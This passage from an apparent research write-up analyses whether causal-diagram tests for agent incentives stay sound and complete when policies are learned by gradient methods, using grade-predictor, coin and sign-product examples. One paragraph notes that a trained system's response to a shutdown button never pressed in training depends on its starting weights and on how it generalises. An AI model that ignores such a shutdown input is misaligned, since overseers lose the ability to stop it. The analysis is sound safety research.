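Optimality appears only in the first and last lines. The third line is the causal step, that when the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to a utility node, changing how $X$ behaves cannot change the payoff of a policy that ignores the useless inputs.

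The instrumental control proof instead starts with "any policy". If the diagram has no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, then it lacks a directed path from $D$ to $X$, from $X$ to a utility node, or both.

- If $D$ has no directed path to $X$, then changing the decision leaves $X$ alone, so $X_d(\varepsilon)=X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting of the noise. Replacing $X$ by $X_d$ replaces it with itself.
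- If $X$ has no directed path to any utility node, then no value of $X$ makes a difference to utility, and $X_d$ is one such value.

Either way $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$, so the two expectations in the definition are equal in every context. The first equality holds separately for each setting of the noise, so it does not depend on probabilities, the payoff or how good the policy is. It holds whether the recommender is perfect, badly trained or untrained.

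The test therefore stays sound for every learning rule, as long as the diagram accurately describes training. This requires that training episodes not affect one another. If the posts a recommender shows today change the opinions of the users it learns from tomorrow, the decision has an influence that a one-episode diagram leaves out and the proof does not cover.

| Test | Steps that use optimality | Enough for soundness with a learner |
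|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Lemma 25, and the claim that an agent without $X$ does as well as possible | training without $X$ ends in an optimal policy |
| Response incentive | Lemma 25, which supplies one optimal policy that does not respond | training ends in optimal policies, each context has a single best decision, and interventions stay on support |
| Value of control | Lemma 25 in the changed model, and the final inequality in the original one | training in the original model ends in an optimal policy |
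| Instrumental control incentive | none | training episodes do not affect one another |

The first three entries in the last column are not published results. They also assume separate episodes, and the arguments for them are new.

### What survives when training ends in an optimal policy

A decision context is *on support* if it has positive probability in training. Expected utility is a probability-weighted average over contexts, so a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses a best decision in every context on support. Its decisions in other contexts don't affect its expected utility. If the agent makes only one decision, its policy can't affect which contexts occur, because its observations come before it acts.

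Some learning rules lead to optimal policies in the limit. A *softmax policy* keeps a score $\theta(c,d)$ for every context $c$ and decision $d$, and chooses $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta(c,d)}$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that gradient ascent on these scores, with exact gradients and a small enough step, makes expected utility converge to its maximum. The shortfall after $t$ updates is at most a constant divided by $t$. Their theorem covers tasks with many steps and assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the first one. In a one-step task, the states are decision contexts, each with its own scores, so the result holds for the contexts on support. Expected utility varies continuously with the policy, so every policy in the limit set attains the maximum.

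When training leaves no shortfall, the learned value of information equals the optimal value, so that test stays sound. So does the value of control test. If it says no, then for every $g^X$

$$\mathcal{V}_L(\mathcal{M}_{g^X},\pi_0)\le\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X})\le\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})=\mathcal{V}_L(\mathcal{M},\pi_0).$$

The first inequality holds for any learner because no learner can do better than the optimum. The second is the published chain. Only the equality requires training to succeed.

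Off-support behaviour plays no part in this, because value of information and value of control compare training runs that are each scored on the contexts they trained on. A response incentive compares what one fixed policy does in two contexts, and the second of them may be new to it. Soundness of the response test therefore needs two further conditions:

- **Unique best decisions.** In every context on support, one decision has a higher expected utility than all the others.
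- **Interventions on support.** Any context that an intervention on $X$ can produce has positive probability in training.

Under these conditions, if the test says no, *no* limit policy responds to $X$. The proof is short.

1. Let $\pi$ be a limit policy. It is optimal and each context on support has only one best decision, so $\pi$ always takes that decision there.
2. Given $r$, the expected utility of every decision is the same for all values of $n$ that can occur with it. The best decision is therefore a function of $r$ alone. Call it $d^*(r)$.
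3. The minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$, so an intervention $do(X=x)$ leaves $r$ as it was. It may change $n$ to some other value $n'$.
4. The context $(r,n')$ is on support, by the second condition. The decision was $d^*(r)$ before the intervention and is $d^*(r)$ after it, so $D_x(\varepsilon)=D(\varepsilon)$.

The result therefore covers the "some" reading of a response incentive as well as the "every" reading.

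Both conditions can fail, and the formula for the gradient makes it easy to see how. For a one-step task, the formula that Mei and colleagues use reduces to

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]}{\partial\theta(c,d)}=P(c)\;\pi(d\mid c)\;A(c,d),\qquad A(c,d)=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_d\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}\mid c].$$

The *advantage* $A$ is the expected payoff of $d$ minus the policy's average payoff in that context. Training changes nothing where the product is zero, as it is when all decisions are equally good, which makes $A$ zero, or when the context never occurs, which makes $P(c)$ zero.

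### Tied decisions

When $\delta=0$ in the grade predictor, all predictions are equally good, so gradient ascent leaves the starting policy unchanged, as the multiplication rule did. Suppose this policy predicts "high" with probability 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women throughout training. If a single random number determines each prediction, changing an applicant's gender changes the prediction one time in ten. Both genders occur in training and every policy is optimal, so uniqueness is the only condition that fails.

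Complete ties are a somewhat degenerate case, because there is nothing to learn. Partial ties, where several decisions share first place and others are worse, can do more damage. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when a softmax policy climbs the exact gradient in very small steps, the odds between two outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

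$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,A_i-p_j\,A_j.$$

If the two are equally good, and better than the policy's current average, the more likely one increases its lead in probability. They describe the effect as occurring even when rewards are equal, which is right when some options are tied for the highest reward but not when every option is tied, because all the advantages are then zero.

The end point is easy to work out. Let all applicants get high grades, and give the predictor three possible outputs: "high" and "very high", which both count as correct and pay 1, and "low", which pays 0. For men the starting probabilities are 0.26, 0.24 and 0.50, and for women the first two are swapped. Within either group, write $p_1,p_2,p_3$ for the probabilities, $\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3$ for the scores, and $Z$ for the sum of the three exponentials, so that $p_1=e^{\theta_1}/Z$. Both correct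 outputs have advantage $1-(p_1+p_2)=p_3$. With $c$ as the context,

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-\theta_1}=-e^{-\theta_1}\,P(c)\,p_1\,p_3=-\frac{P(c)\,p_3}{Z},$$

and the calculation for $\theta_2$ gives exactly the same rate. The difference $e^{-\theta_2}-e^{-\theta_1}$ therefore never changes. For men it starts out positive, which puts a ceiling on $\theta_2$. Training drives the probability of "low" to zero, the three scores always add up to the same total, and $\theta_2$ is stuck below its ceiling, so $\theta_1$ has to grow without limit. In the end the predictor says "high" for every man and, by the same argument, "very high" for every woman. A starting difference of two percentage points has become a complete separation by gender, at no cost in accuracy.

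Other learning rules treat ties differently. The multiplication rule preserves the starting odds between tied decisions, and so does a method that developers commonly use to fine-tune language models, which penalises a policy $\pi$ for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under reward $R$ with such a penalty of strength $\beta$,

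$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y\mid x)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Answers with equal reward get multiplied by equal factors, so their ratio remains that of the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that as the penalty shrinks to nothing this policy approaches the base model restricted to correct answers. In his example three answers are correct and have base probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and in the limit they have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Now suppose the base model swaps the first two numbers when the user has a different name. The trained model swaps them too, and changing only the name then changes the answer 24% of the time.

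An *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many decisions, removes the dependence instead. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the unique best policy chooses $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_d\mid c]/\tau}$, and Mei and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent converges to it. By the lemma's d-separation argument, these expected utilities are the same for all values of $n$ that occur with a given $r$. The limit policy therefore ignores the nonrequisite observations on support, even when decisions tie. The response test stays sound for this learner without the uniqueness condition, though it still requires interventions to stay on support. It is sound even though the limit policy is not optimal, since that policy sometimes chooses worse decisions.

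This guarantee covers exact gradients and a separate score for each context, and results can differ in practice. Sinha and colleagues trained agents to walk on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Although every run included entropy regularisation, the policy trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models to reason, put most of its probability on one of the four regions.

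### Whether ties are rare enough to exclude

There is a respectable mathematical argument for ignoring ties. Suppose a model's probabilities and payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Two decisions tie in a given context only if those numbers satisfy a particular polynomial equation. Unless the decision affects no utility, some models of the graph violate the equation, so its solutions have zero volume in the space of models. Carey's thesis cites Meek's similar result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models of a graph. By this standard, the response test is sound in almost every model once the other conditions hold.

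Convergence theorems often make the same exclusion. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence for a learner that sees one sampled reward at a time instead of the exact gradient, assuming that no two actions have the same average reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate under the same assumption. It leaves the case with ties open but conjectures that the algorithm still works there. A version of the response result for sampled rewards can therefore use a published theorem whose assumption already implies uniqueness.

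Designers write reward functions by hand and often use round numbers, rather than drawing them from a continuous distribution, so exact ties are more likely. Dymetman's paper concerns the most popular kind of reward for training language models to reason, in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. All correct answers then receive the same reward of 1, including proofs worded differently and programs with different variable names, so infinitely many policies achieve a perfect score. Ties are probably rare for a classifier with a graded loss, but they are normal for a language model with a right-or-wrong reward. In that case, soundness has to come from how the learning rule chooses among the tied policies.

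### Contexts that training never reaches

For the second counterexample, suppose a women's college trains the grade predictor on its own past students. Let $\delta=\tfrac14$, so that each school has a unique best prediction, and start the softmax policy with equal probabilities in every context. For women from the first school, the probability of "high" rises towards 1. The scores for men never change, because $P(c)=0$ for all of their contexts. If an intervention changes an applicant from the first school from a woman to a man, the predictor still gives each prediction probability $\tfrac12$, so half of the predictions change. The limit policy is optimal and the best decisions are unique, so only the support condition fails. The predictor will respond to gender from every starting policy that gives both predictions a nonzero probability.

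Mei and colleagues use a similar construction to show that their convergence theorem needs some assumption about coverage. Their example consists of separate one-step problems. If training never starts in one of them, the gradient for that problem is zero whatever the scores are.

A neural network doesn't keep a separate score for each context, so what it learns about women will carry over to men in some form, but not necessarily a helpful one. Take a predictor whose log-odds on "high" are $b+wg$, where $g$ is $1$ for women and $-1$ for men, and both weights start at zero. Every training applicant is a woman, and 80% of applicants of either gender get high grades. Since $g$ is always 1 in training, the two weights have identical effects, and each gradient step raises them by the same amount. The log-odds for women grow without limit, while those for men stay at $b-w=0$. The starting policy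 didn't depend on gender, so training created the dependence.

This can also happen when an input varies. Suppose an application form records gender in two boxes, both filled in from the same register, and the training data include many men and women. The two boxes always agree, so intervening on only one of them produces a form on which they disagree, and the training data contain no such form. Interventions generally break correlations that always held in the training data, because they change a variable without changing the causes it shares with other variables.

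Models with off-support contexts, like models with ties, make up zero volume in the space of possible models. A model with randomly drawn probabilities gives every context some positive chance, including forms with a clerical error in one box. The theorem therefore holds for almost all models, but this doesn't help the designer much, because the factor $P(c)$ sets the speed of learning. With small steps, a context that occurs one time in a million takes a million times as many updates as one that always occurs.

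The remedy for ties doesn't work here either. An entropy bonus changes the advantages in the gradient formula, but Mei and colleagues' formula for that case still contains the factor $P(c)$. A penalty for diverging from the base model has the same weakness when it is averaged over the training prompts. No change to the objective can favor one behavior over another in a context that contributes nothing to the objective.

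Designers also tend to ask about off-support contexts. Everitt and colleagues give a shutdown button as an example of something a system ought to respond to. If nobody presses the button during training, it is a constant input, and how the trained system responds to a later press depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalises. The original theorem avoids this issue because a single optimal policy that ignores the press is enough to rule out an incentive. Such a policy exists because optimal policies can differ freely off support, but training produces one particular policy, which need not ignore the press.

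An easy way to prevent an unwanted response is to actually build the minimal reduction, in which all nonrequisite inputs are deleted. Lemma 25 guarantees that deleting them does not reduce attainable utility. A variable that fails the graphical criterion then has no directed path to the decision, so no policy can respond to it, regardless of ties between decisions or gaps in the training data. This works for a gender box on a form, but it is much harder when irrelevant information is mixed in with relevant information, as when an applicant's first name appears in an essay that the predictor needs to read.

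## Soundness while training is under way

The soundness results for value of information, response and value of control all describe the end of training, but developers usually stop earlier. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) points out that limited computing resources can leave a trained system far from the limit that most theory describes. Before training reaches that limit, the tests for response and value of control can give a wrong "no", even if decisions never tie and every context is on support. A small example shows this. The derivations below are new except where a source is cited.

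### An irrelevant coin

In the diagram $O\to D\to U$, the agent sees a coin $O$ and chooses $D=0$ or $D=1$, and its utility equals $D$. The coin is a nonrequisite observation because its only path to utility runs through the decision. The minimal reduction deletes the arrow $O\to D$, so the published theorems rule out both a response incentive and positive value of control for $O$.

Now let the agent learn. For each value $o$ of the coin the policy has one score $\theta_o$, and it chooses $D=1$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_o)=1/(1+e^{-\theta_o})$. Both scores start at zero, so the policy starts by choosing at random. Training follows *gradient flow*, which is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, and $t$ measures how much training has taken place. Expected utility is $\sum_o P(o)\,\sigma(\theta_o)$, so each score rises at the rate

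$$\frac{d\theta_o}{dt}=P(o)\,\sigma(\theta_o)\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta_o)\bigr)=\frac{P(o)}{(1+e^{-\theta_o})(1+e^{\theta_o})}=\frac{P(o)}{2+2\cosh\theta_o},$$

where $\cosh\theta=(e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta})/2$. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and integrating from zero gives

$$\theta_o+\sinh\theta_o=\frac{P(o)\,t}{2},\qquad \sinh\theta=\frac{e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta}}{2}.$$

The left side increases with $\theta_o$, so there is exactly one solution for each $t$.

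Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. At $t=10$ the right side is 4.5 for $O=1$ and 0.5 for $O=0$. The solutions are $\theta_1\approx1.74$ and $\theta_0\approx0.249$, so the policy chooses $D=1$ with probability 0.851 after a 1 and 0.562 after a 0. If a single random number determines each decision, turning the coin over changes the decision 29% of the time. At $t=100$ the two probabilities are 0.988 and 0.865, so the decision changes 12% of the time, and this share falls to zero only as $t\to\infty$.

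Both conditions from the previous section hold here. $D=1$ is the unique best decision, and both sides of the coin come up in training. The policy responds to the coin only because it has had nine times as much training on one side as on the other.

### Why fixing the coin helps

With a fair coin the two scores are always equal, so the policy never responds to $O$. The coin nevertheless has value of control. Write $h(s)$ for the probability of choosing $D=1$ in a context that has had an amount $s$ of training, which means solving $\theta+\sinh\theta=s/2$ and setting $h(s)=\sigma(\theta)$. A context that occurs with probability $P(o)$ gets only that share of the training, so expected utility at time $t$ is

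$$\sum_o P(o)\,h\bigl(P(o)\,t\bigr).$$

Fixing the coin at 1 and retraining from the same start gives $h(t)$ instead. This is larger at every $t>0$ because $h$ is increasing, and no other intervention on the coin does better.

| Training time $t$ | Expected utility, fair coin | Expected utility, coin fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.865 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.012 |
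| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The gain peaks at about 0.116, near $t=7.5$, and then falls toward zero. It would be zero throughout for an agent that is already optimal. The firm in Shachter and Heckerman's example likewise gains nothing from fixing its demand forecast at one value. But a learner can gain from fixing an input because it then has fewer situations to learn about.

For large $s$, $h(s)$ is approximately $1-1/s$. A coin value with probability $P(o)$ therefore leaves a shortfall of about $1/(P(o)\,t)$ in its own context, and contributes $P(o)$ times that, or $1/t$, to the average. Late in training, the average shortfall with an irrelevant input that has $K$ values is about $K/t$, however common or rare each value is, and holding the input fixed reduces it to $1/t$. If the $K$ values are equally likely, expected utility is exactly $h(t/K)$ at all times, so the learner needs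 $K$ times as much training to do equally well. Ten independent fair coins would multiply the training time by 1,024.

That figure is for a policy that learns each context separately. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied gradient flow in a similar problem with two contexts and two actions. With separate parameters, learning in each context follows the same equation as learning for a coin value that always occurs. They then added a parameter that both contexts share. Because each context has a different correct action, progress on one could hold back the other, and learning often stalled for long periods.

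In the coin example, sharing weights between contexts helps because $D=1$ is right in both. If each score is the sum of a shared weight and its own weight, it rises at a rate of $1.5\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$ when the coin is fair and $2\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$ when it is fixed. At $t=10$, expected utility is 0.912 with the fair coin and 0.936 with the fixed one. The gain from fixing the coin is still positive, but it has shrunk from 0.11 to 0.024, which is probably closer to what a neural network would show.

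The effect does not depend on learning from rewards either. A classifier usually maximises the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. As Schaul and colleagues note, this removes from the gradient a factor that slows learning when the correct action is unlikely. If $D=1$ is always the correct label, the solution becomes $\theta_o+e^{\theta_o}=1+P(o)\,t$. At $t=10$, the fair coin gives 0.818 and the fixed coin 0.898.

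### The original test still limits the gain

Theorem 16 can't rule out value of control during training, but it does limit how large it can be. If the test says no for $X$, a policy retrained after any intervention on $X$ still earns at most $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$, just as in the limit of training. Hence

$$\text{gain at time } t\;\le\;\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\mathcal{U}],$$

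where $\pi_t$ is the policy from the original, unchanged run. The gain can't exceed what that run still has left to learn. For the fair coin at $t=10$ the limit is 0.245, a little more than twice the actual gain.

Known convergence rates give bounds on the incentive. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) considers a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $N$ actions with unknown average payoffs. For gradient flow from equal probabilities, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall at time $t$ is at most $N^2/(\alpha t)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each decision context is a bandit problem with its own scores, and its frequency $P(c)$ replaces $\alpha$. Averaging over $K$ contexts cancels the frequencies again and gives a bound of $KN^2/t$, which is 0.8 for the coin at $t=10$. Walton describes the dependence on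 $N$ as very pessimistic.

Real learners see sampled payoffs rather than exact gradients. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds their *regret*, the total payoff lost over $n$ rounds compared with always taking the best action. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough, expected regret with $k$ actions is at most a constant times

$$\frac{k\log(k)\log(n)}{\eta}.$$

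The proof allows several actions to tie for best. The permitted learning rate shrinks as $1/\log(nk)$, so the loss over $n$ rounds grows roughly as the square of $\log n$, and the average loss per round goes to zero. Applying this result to each context separately also limits how much a learner could gain, over its whole training, from controlling a variable that fails the original test.

The small learning rate matters, and the permitted rate also depends on the square of the gap between the best action and the next best. Lattimore cites a lower bound for the continuous-time version of the algorithm, which shows that if the learning rate is a large enough multiple of that square, regret on some problems is proportional to $n$ even when $n$ is large. The limit on the gain then doesn't shrink enough to be useful.

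### How long the early stage lasts

In larger systems, the early stage can take up most of a typical training run. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on data in which a minority group made up about 3% of the examples. They first fitted the network to the majority alone and then continued on all the data. Reaching the corresponding predictor for the full data took an average of 469 passes through the data over 30 runs, although its weights differed from those of the majority-only predictor by only about 0.6%. Training commonly lasts a few hundred passes, so it might well stop before the minority has had its full effect.

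Unlike the coin, the minority's features in that experiment matter for correct prediction, so the comparison is only about how slowly training picks up rare cases.

Jain and colleagues' setting is closer to the coin's, and shows another way a learner can use an input it will later drop. They derived the exact path of a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. The data contain a misleading feature that is easy to learn, along with the features that determine the label. In one case, the misleading feature alone gives the right answer for 90% of examples. The classifier first aligns almost completely with that feature, then shifts to the real rule. According to their formulas, the second stage is about 160 times slower than the first in this case. A classifier stopped early would therefore respond strongly to a feature that the fully trained one hardly uses.

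They also found that the favoured group can change during training. In one setting, the classifier's error falls faster at first for the group with more varied data, but the better-represented group ends up with the lower error. It could therefore be wrong to infer which group is favoured at the end of training from error rates halfway through, or the reverse.

### A test for every finite time

The only change needed to make the test for value of control sound during training is to drop the minimal reduction, which assumes that the learner already ignores its useless inputs, when it may not yet do so.

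Consider any learner that sees only a *record* of each training episode, consisting of the observations, the decision and the utilities. Assume that the decision can affect utility and that episodes are independent, in the sense that the noise is drawn afresh each time and nothing carries over except the policy. *Retrained value of control* is the trajectory version of value of control, with both training runs starting from the same policy. The repaired criterion is:

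> A variable $X$ other than the decision can have retrained value of control at some finite time if and only if the unreduced diagram has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

A utility node counts as having a path to itself. Everitt and colleagues credit the condition to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*. Theorem 16 replaced it with a more precise one, but the older condition is the right one during training.

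**Soundness.** Suppose the diagram has no directed path from $X$ to a utility node, and let $g^X$ be any soft intervention.

1. $X$ has no directed path to $D$ either. If it had one, the path could continue from $D$ to a utility node.
2. Every observation has an arrow into $D$. So $X$ is not an observation and has no path to one, and nothing in the record is $X$ or a descendant of $X$.
3. Run the learner twice, once in $\mathcal{M}$ and once in $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$, with the same starting policy, the same random seed and the same noise in each episode. The intervention changes only $X$ and its descendants, so the first episode produces the same record in both runs.
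4. The same record leads to the same update, so both runs enter the second episode with the same policy. By repetition, they have the same policy at every time $t$.
5. That policy earns the same utility in both models, since no utility node descends from $X$. The gain is exactly zero.

The argument does not depend on how the learner turns records into policies, so it holds for any algorithm, good or bad, and for any learning rate or starting policy. It also covers exact gradients, because they depend only on the probability of each record under each policy, which $g^X$ does not change. The assumption that the decision can affect utility is needed only to show that the policies agree. Without it, the gain is still zero because neither the policy nor $X$ affects utility.

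The learner may also see any other variable that has a directed path to utility. This matters for the grade predictor, since a classifier normally learns from the true grade and not just from whether its prediction was right. If $X$ had a path to the grade, it would also have one to accuracy, through the grade. Seeing variables with no path to utility can break the proof. Suppose an engineer also trains the predictor to guess each applicant's favourite sport, which has no path to accuracy. An intervention on the sport changes what the network learns, and if the two tasks share weights, it can also change the accuracy of the grade predictions.

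**Completeness.** Suppose there is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. There are two cases.

If one such path avoids the decision, the copying model from Everitt and colleagues' completeness proof applies. In that model, $X$ is 0, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Intervening to set $X$ to 1 raises utility from 0 to 1 whatever the policy is, so the gain exists at every time and for every learner.

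If all the paths run through the decision, we can build the coin example along any one of them. Let $X$ be a fair coin. Every variable between $X$ and $D$ copies $X$, every variable between $D$ and utility copies $D$, and all other variables are 0. The agent therefore sees two contexts, each half the time, and its utility equals its decision. If the learner follows gradient flow starting from zero scores, fixing $X$ raises expected utility at every $t>0$, by 0.11 at $t=10$.

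In the second case, the criterion is complete for the class of learners as a whole, but a particular learner may lack the incentive. The multiplication rule from the earlier grade example updates every context at the same speed, however rare the context is. A learner using this rule gains nothing from fixing an irrelevant input if it starts with even odds in every context. If it starts with better odds for one value of the input than for another, fixing the input at the better value helps until the policy has converged for both values. A sharper test would have to use facts about the learning rule or the starting policy that aren't in the graph.

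Using the unreduced diagram also repairs the response test. At a finite time, a policy can respond to $X$ only if that diagram has a directed path from $X$ to the decision. If there is such a path, a response can occur, for example when the result of a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten is copied along it. Everitt and colleagues cite this condition, from Kusner and colleagues' work on counterfactual fairness, as the test for whether a predictor *could* be unfair. Only this wider test is safe for a predictor that is still being trained.

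### What this changes for the grade predictor

Theorem 16 and the repaired test give different results for exactly those variables whose paths to utility all include an arrow from a nonrequisite observation into the decision. They give the same results for every variable in the content diagram. In the grade diagram they differ on gender, the only non-decision variable that Theorem 16 excluded, so the repaired test can't rule out value of control for anything in that diagram.

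The criterion still rules out variables that don't affect anything relevant. If the university awarded a scholarship based on the actual grade, and the award affected neither the predictor's inputs nor its accuracy, no intervention on the scholarship could help a learner at any time.

The size of the gender effect is easy to work out from the figures above. Let $\delta=\tfrac14$, so that the best prediction for each school is right three quarters of the time, and let half the applicants at each school be men. The predictor has four contexts, each with probability $\tfrac14$, and one score for each. The better prediction is worth $2\delta=\tfrac12$ more than the worse one, which halves the speed of learning, so the equation becomes

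$$\theta_c+\sinh\theta_c=\frac{P(c)\,t}{4}.$$

At $t=40$ the right side is 2.5, and the predictor makes the better prediction with probability 0.755. Its accuracy is $0.25+0.5\times0.755$, or about 0.627. If all the applicants are women, there are two contexts instead of four, the right side is 5, and accuracy is about 0.683. So a team that chose the applicant pool that produced the most accurate predictor would prefer a pool of one gender, even though gender provides no information about grades.

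That higher accuracy holds only for the pool it came from. Like the women's college predictor, this one guesses at random for men, so its accuracy on a mixed group would be about 0.591, lower than if it had trained on both men and women. A designer who expects the pool to become mixed again therefore needs a comparison other than value of control. The predictor itself has no instrumental control incentive on gender at any stage of training.

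Deleting gender from the inputs does better than either pool. The diagram then equals its minimal reduction, so the repaired test and Theorem 16 both rule out value of control for gender at every finite time. The predictor also learns faster because it has only two contexts to learn. At $t=40$, its accuracy is 0.683 for both men and women.

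## Completeness when the policy has to be learned

Completeness is easier to preserve than soundness, because proving it takes only one model with the incentive, and whoever writes the proof may choose that model. A learner's weaknesses therefore matter only if they remove the incentive from every model of the graph. By the inclusion argument, completeness still holds whenever training ends in an optimal policy in the published model, but for the published models a much weaker condition is enough. The derivations below are new except where a source is cited.

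### Copying along a path

For instrumental control incentives, Everitt and colleagues use the copying model shown earlier for the recommender (Lemma 30). The decision is either 0 or 1, and a path through $X$ copies that value to the utility.

Influence through $X$ matters under every policy, including an untrained one, although the published proof covers only the optimal policy, which always chooses 1. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a given policy chooses 1, so its expected utility is $\rho$. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have under decision $d$, utility is $d$. Since $\rho$ can't equal both 0 and 1, utility differs from $\rho$ for at least one decision.

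So the instrumental control test is complete for every learning rule at every time. Its soundness doesn't depend on the learner either, which makes it the only criterion that remains both sound and complete when policies are learned.

The same is true of value of control when a path from $X$ to utility avoids the decision, because of the copying model behind the repaired test (the first case of Lemma 29). The remaining cases all require the agent to use information, and the published model is harder in those cases.

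### The product of signs

Suppose a hidden sign $S_1$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the agent earns $S_1\cdot D$, where its decision $D$ is also $1$ or $-1$. (The published model also allows $D=0$, which is never best.) The agent sees $W=S_0$, which is a second random sign, and $O=S_0\cdot S_1$. In effect, $O$ is an encrypted copy of $S_1$ and $W$ is the key. The agent learns nothing about $S_1$ from either one alone, but their product is $S_0^2\,S_1=S_1$.

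This is Lemma 28 with one collider, since $O$ is a common effect of $S_0$ and $S_1$. In general the path that makes $W$ requisite can run through $m$ colliders, and the model places a hidden sign between each pair of neighbours:

$$W=S_0,\qquad O_i=S_{i-1}\cdot S_i\ \ (i=1,\dots,m),\qquad U=S_m\cdot D.$$

Each hidden sign except the last appears twice in the product of all the observations, so it cancels and the best decision is

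$$D=W\cdot O_1\cdots O_m=S_m.$$

The $m+1$ observations are independent, and each is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. Leaving out any one makes the rest useless.

To show a response incentive on a variable $X$ further upstream, the basic version of the model sets $W=X\cdot S_0$, where $X$ is normally 1. The intervention $do(X=0)$ sets $W$ to 0, so the key is lost. Everitt and colleagues argue that the decision must then change, because an optimal policy earns 1 without the intervention, while a decision made without the key is independent of $S_m$ and matches it only by chance.

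Their argument does not require the policy's expected utility to be 1. If it is nonzero, the policy's decisions are correlated with $S_m$. Its decisions after $do(X=0)$ are not correlated with $S_m$, so some decisions must differ. The argument holds for any behaviour when $W=0$, so it doesn't matter that this context never occurs in training.

The same argument works for value of information and value of control. Without $W$, every policy earns 0, so $W$ has positive learned value of information for any learner that earns more than 0 with it. For value of control, the model starts with $X$ fixed at 0, where every policy also earns 0, and the intervention restores $X$'s normal function. A learner that ends up right 51% of the time earns 0.02 on average, which is enough for all three incentives.

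### Which learners do better than chance

A softmax learner with a separate score for each context does converge to the optimal policy. Each of the $2^{m+1}$ contexts is a bandit problem with one right answer. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that exact gradient ascent with a softmax table converges to the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability, and left the other case open. The condition holds here because every context that training has to cover has probability $2^{-(m+1)}$. The convergence rate that Mei and colleagues later proved also applies. When rewards are sampled, the convergence result in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* applies to each context, because the two decisions have different average payoffs.

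The price is time. With even odds at the start, the equation from the coin example becomes

$$\theta+\sinh\theta=\frac{t}{2^{m+1}},$$

where $\theta$ is the log-odds on the right decision. Reaching 90% accuracy takes $t\approx6.64\times2^{m+1}$. That is about 27 for two observations, 6,800 for ten and 7 million for twenty. From a bad start it takes longer still: *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that softmax learning slows badly when the best action has a probability close to zero. But utility is above zero at every $t>0$ from even odds, so the incentives exist long before the learner is any good.

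With one collider, a linear policy cannot be right in all four contexts. Suppose it chooses $D=1$ with probability $\sigma(aW+cO+b)$. Being right in every context would require $aW+cO+b$ to be positive when $W$ and $O$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. Adding the two inequalities for matching signs gives $b>0$, and adding the other two gives $b<0$, so no weights satisfy all four.

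Training also doesn't begin if the weights start at zero. At that point, the gradient for each weight is half the average of $S_1$ times the corresponding input. Since $S_1\cdot W=O$ and $S_1\cdot O=W$, and $O$, $W$ and $S_1$ all average zero, every gradient is zero.

This looks fatal, but it is partly an accident of the starting point. With $T(x)=\tanh(x/2)$, the expected utility of the linear policy is

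$$\tfrac14\bigl[T(b+a+c)+T(b-a-c)-T(b+a-c)-T(b-a+c)\bigr].$$

For positive $b$, the sum $T(b+s)+T(b-s)$ falls as $s$ moves away from zero, because $\tanh$ flattens out. The whole expression is therefore positive exactly when $|a+c|<|a-c|$, that is, when $a$ and $c$ have opposite signs. Negative $b$ reverses the condition, so utility is positive if and only if $a\,c\,b<0$. Half of all starting weights satisfy this, and gradient flow never lowers utility, so from those starts a linear learner's utility stays above zero. The learner can be right in at most three contexts out of four.

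The failure comes from removing the constant $b$. Without $b$, reversing both inputs swaps the probabilities of the two decisions but does not change the correct answer, so utility is exactly zero for all weights. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and $W$ has no learned value of information in this model.

### Products and neural networks

A large enough network can represent the product, but gradients do little to help it learn the product. Multiplying signs is the same problem as computing their *parity*, which is whether the number of $-1$s is even or odd.

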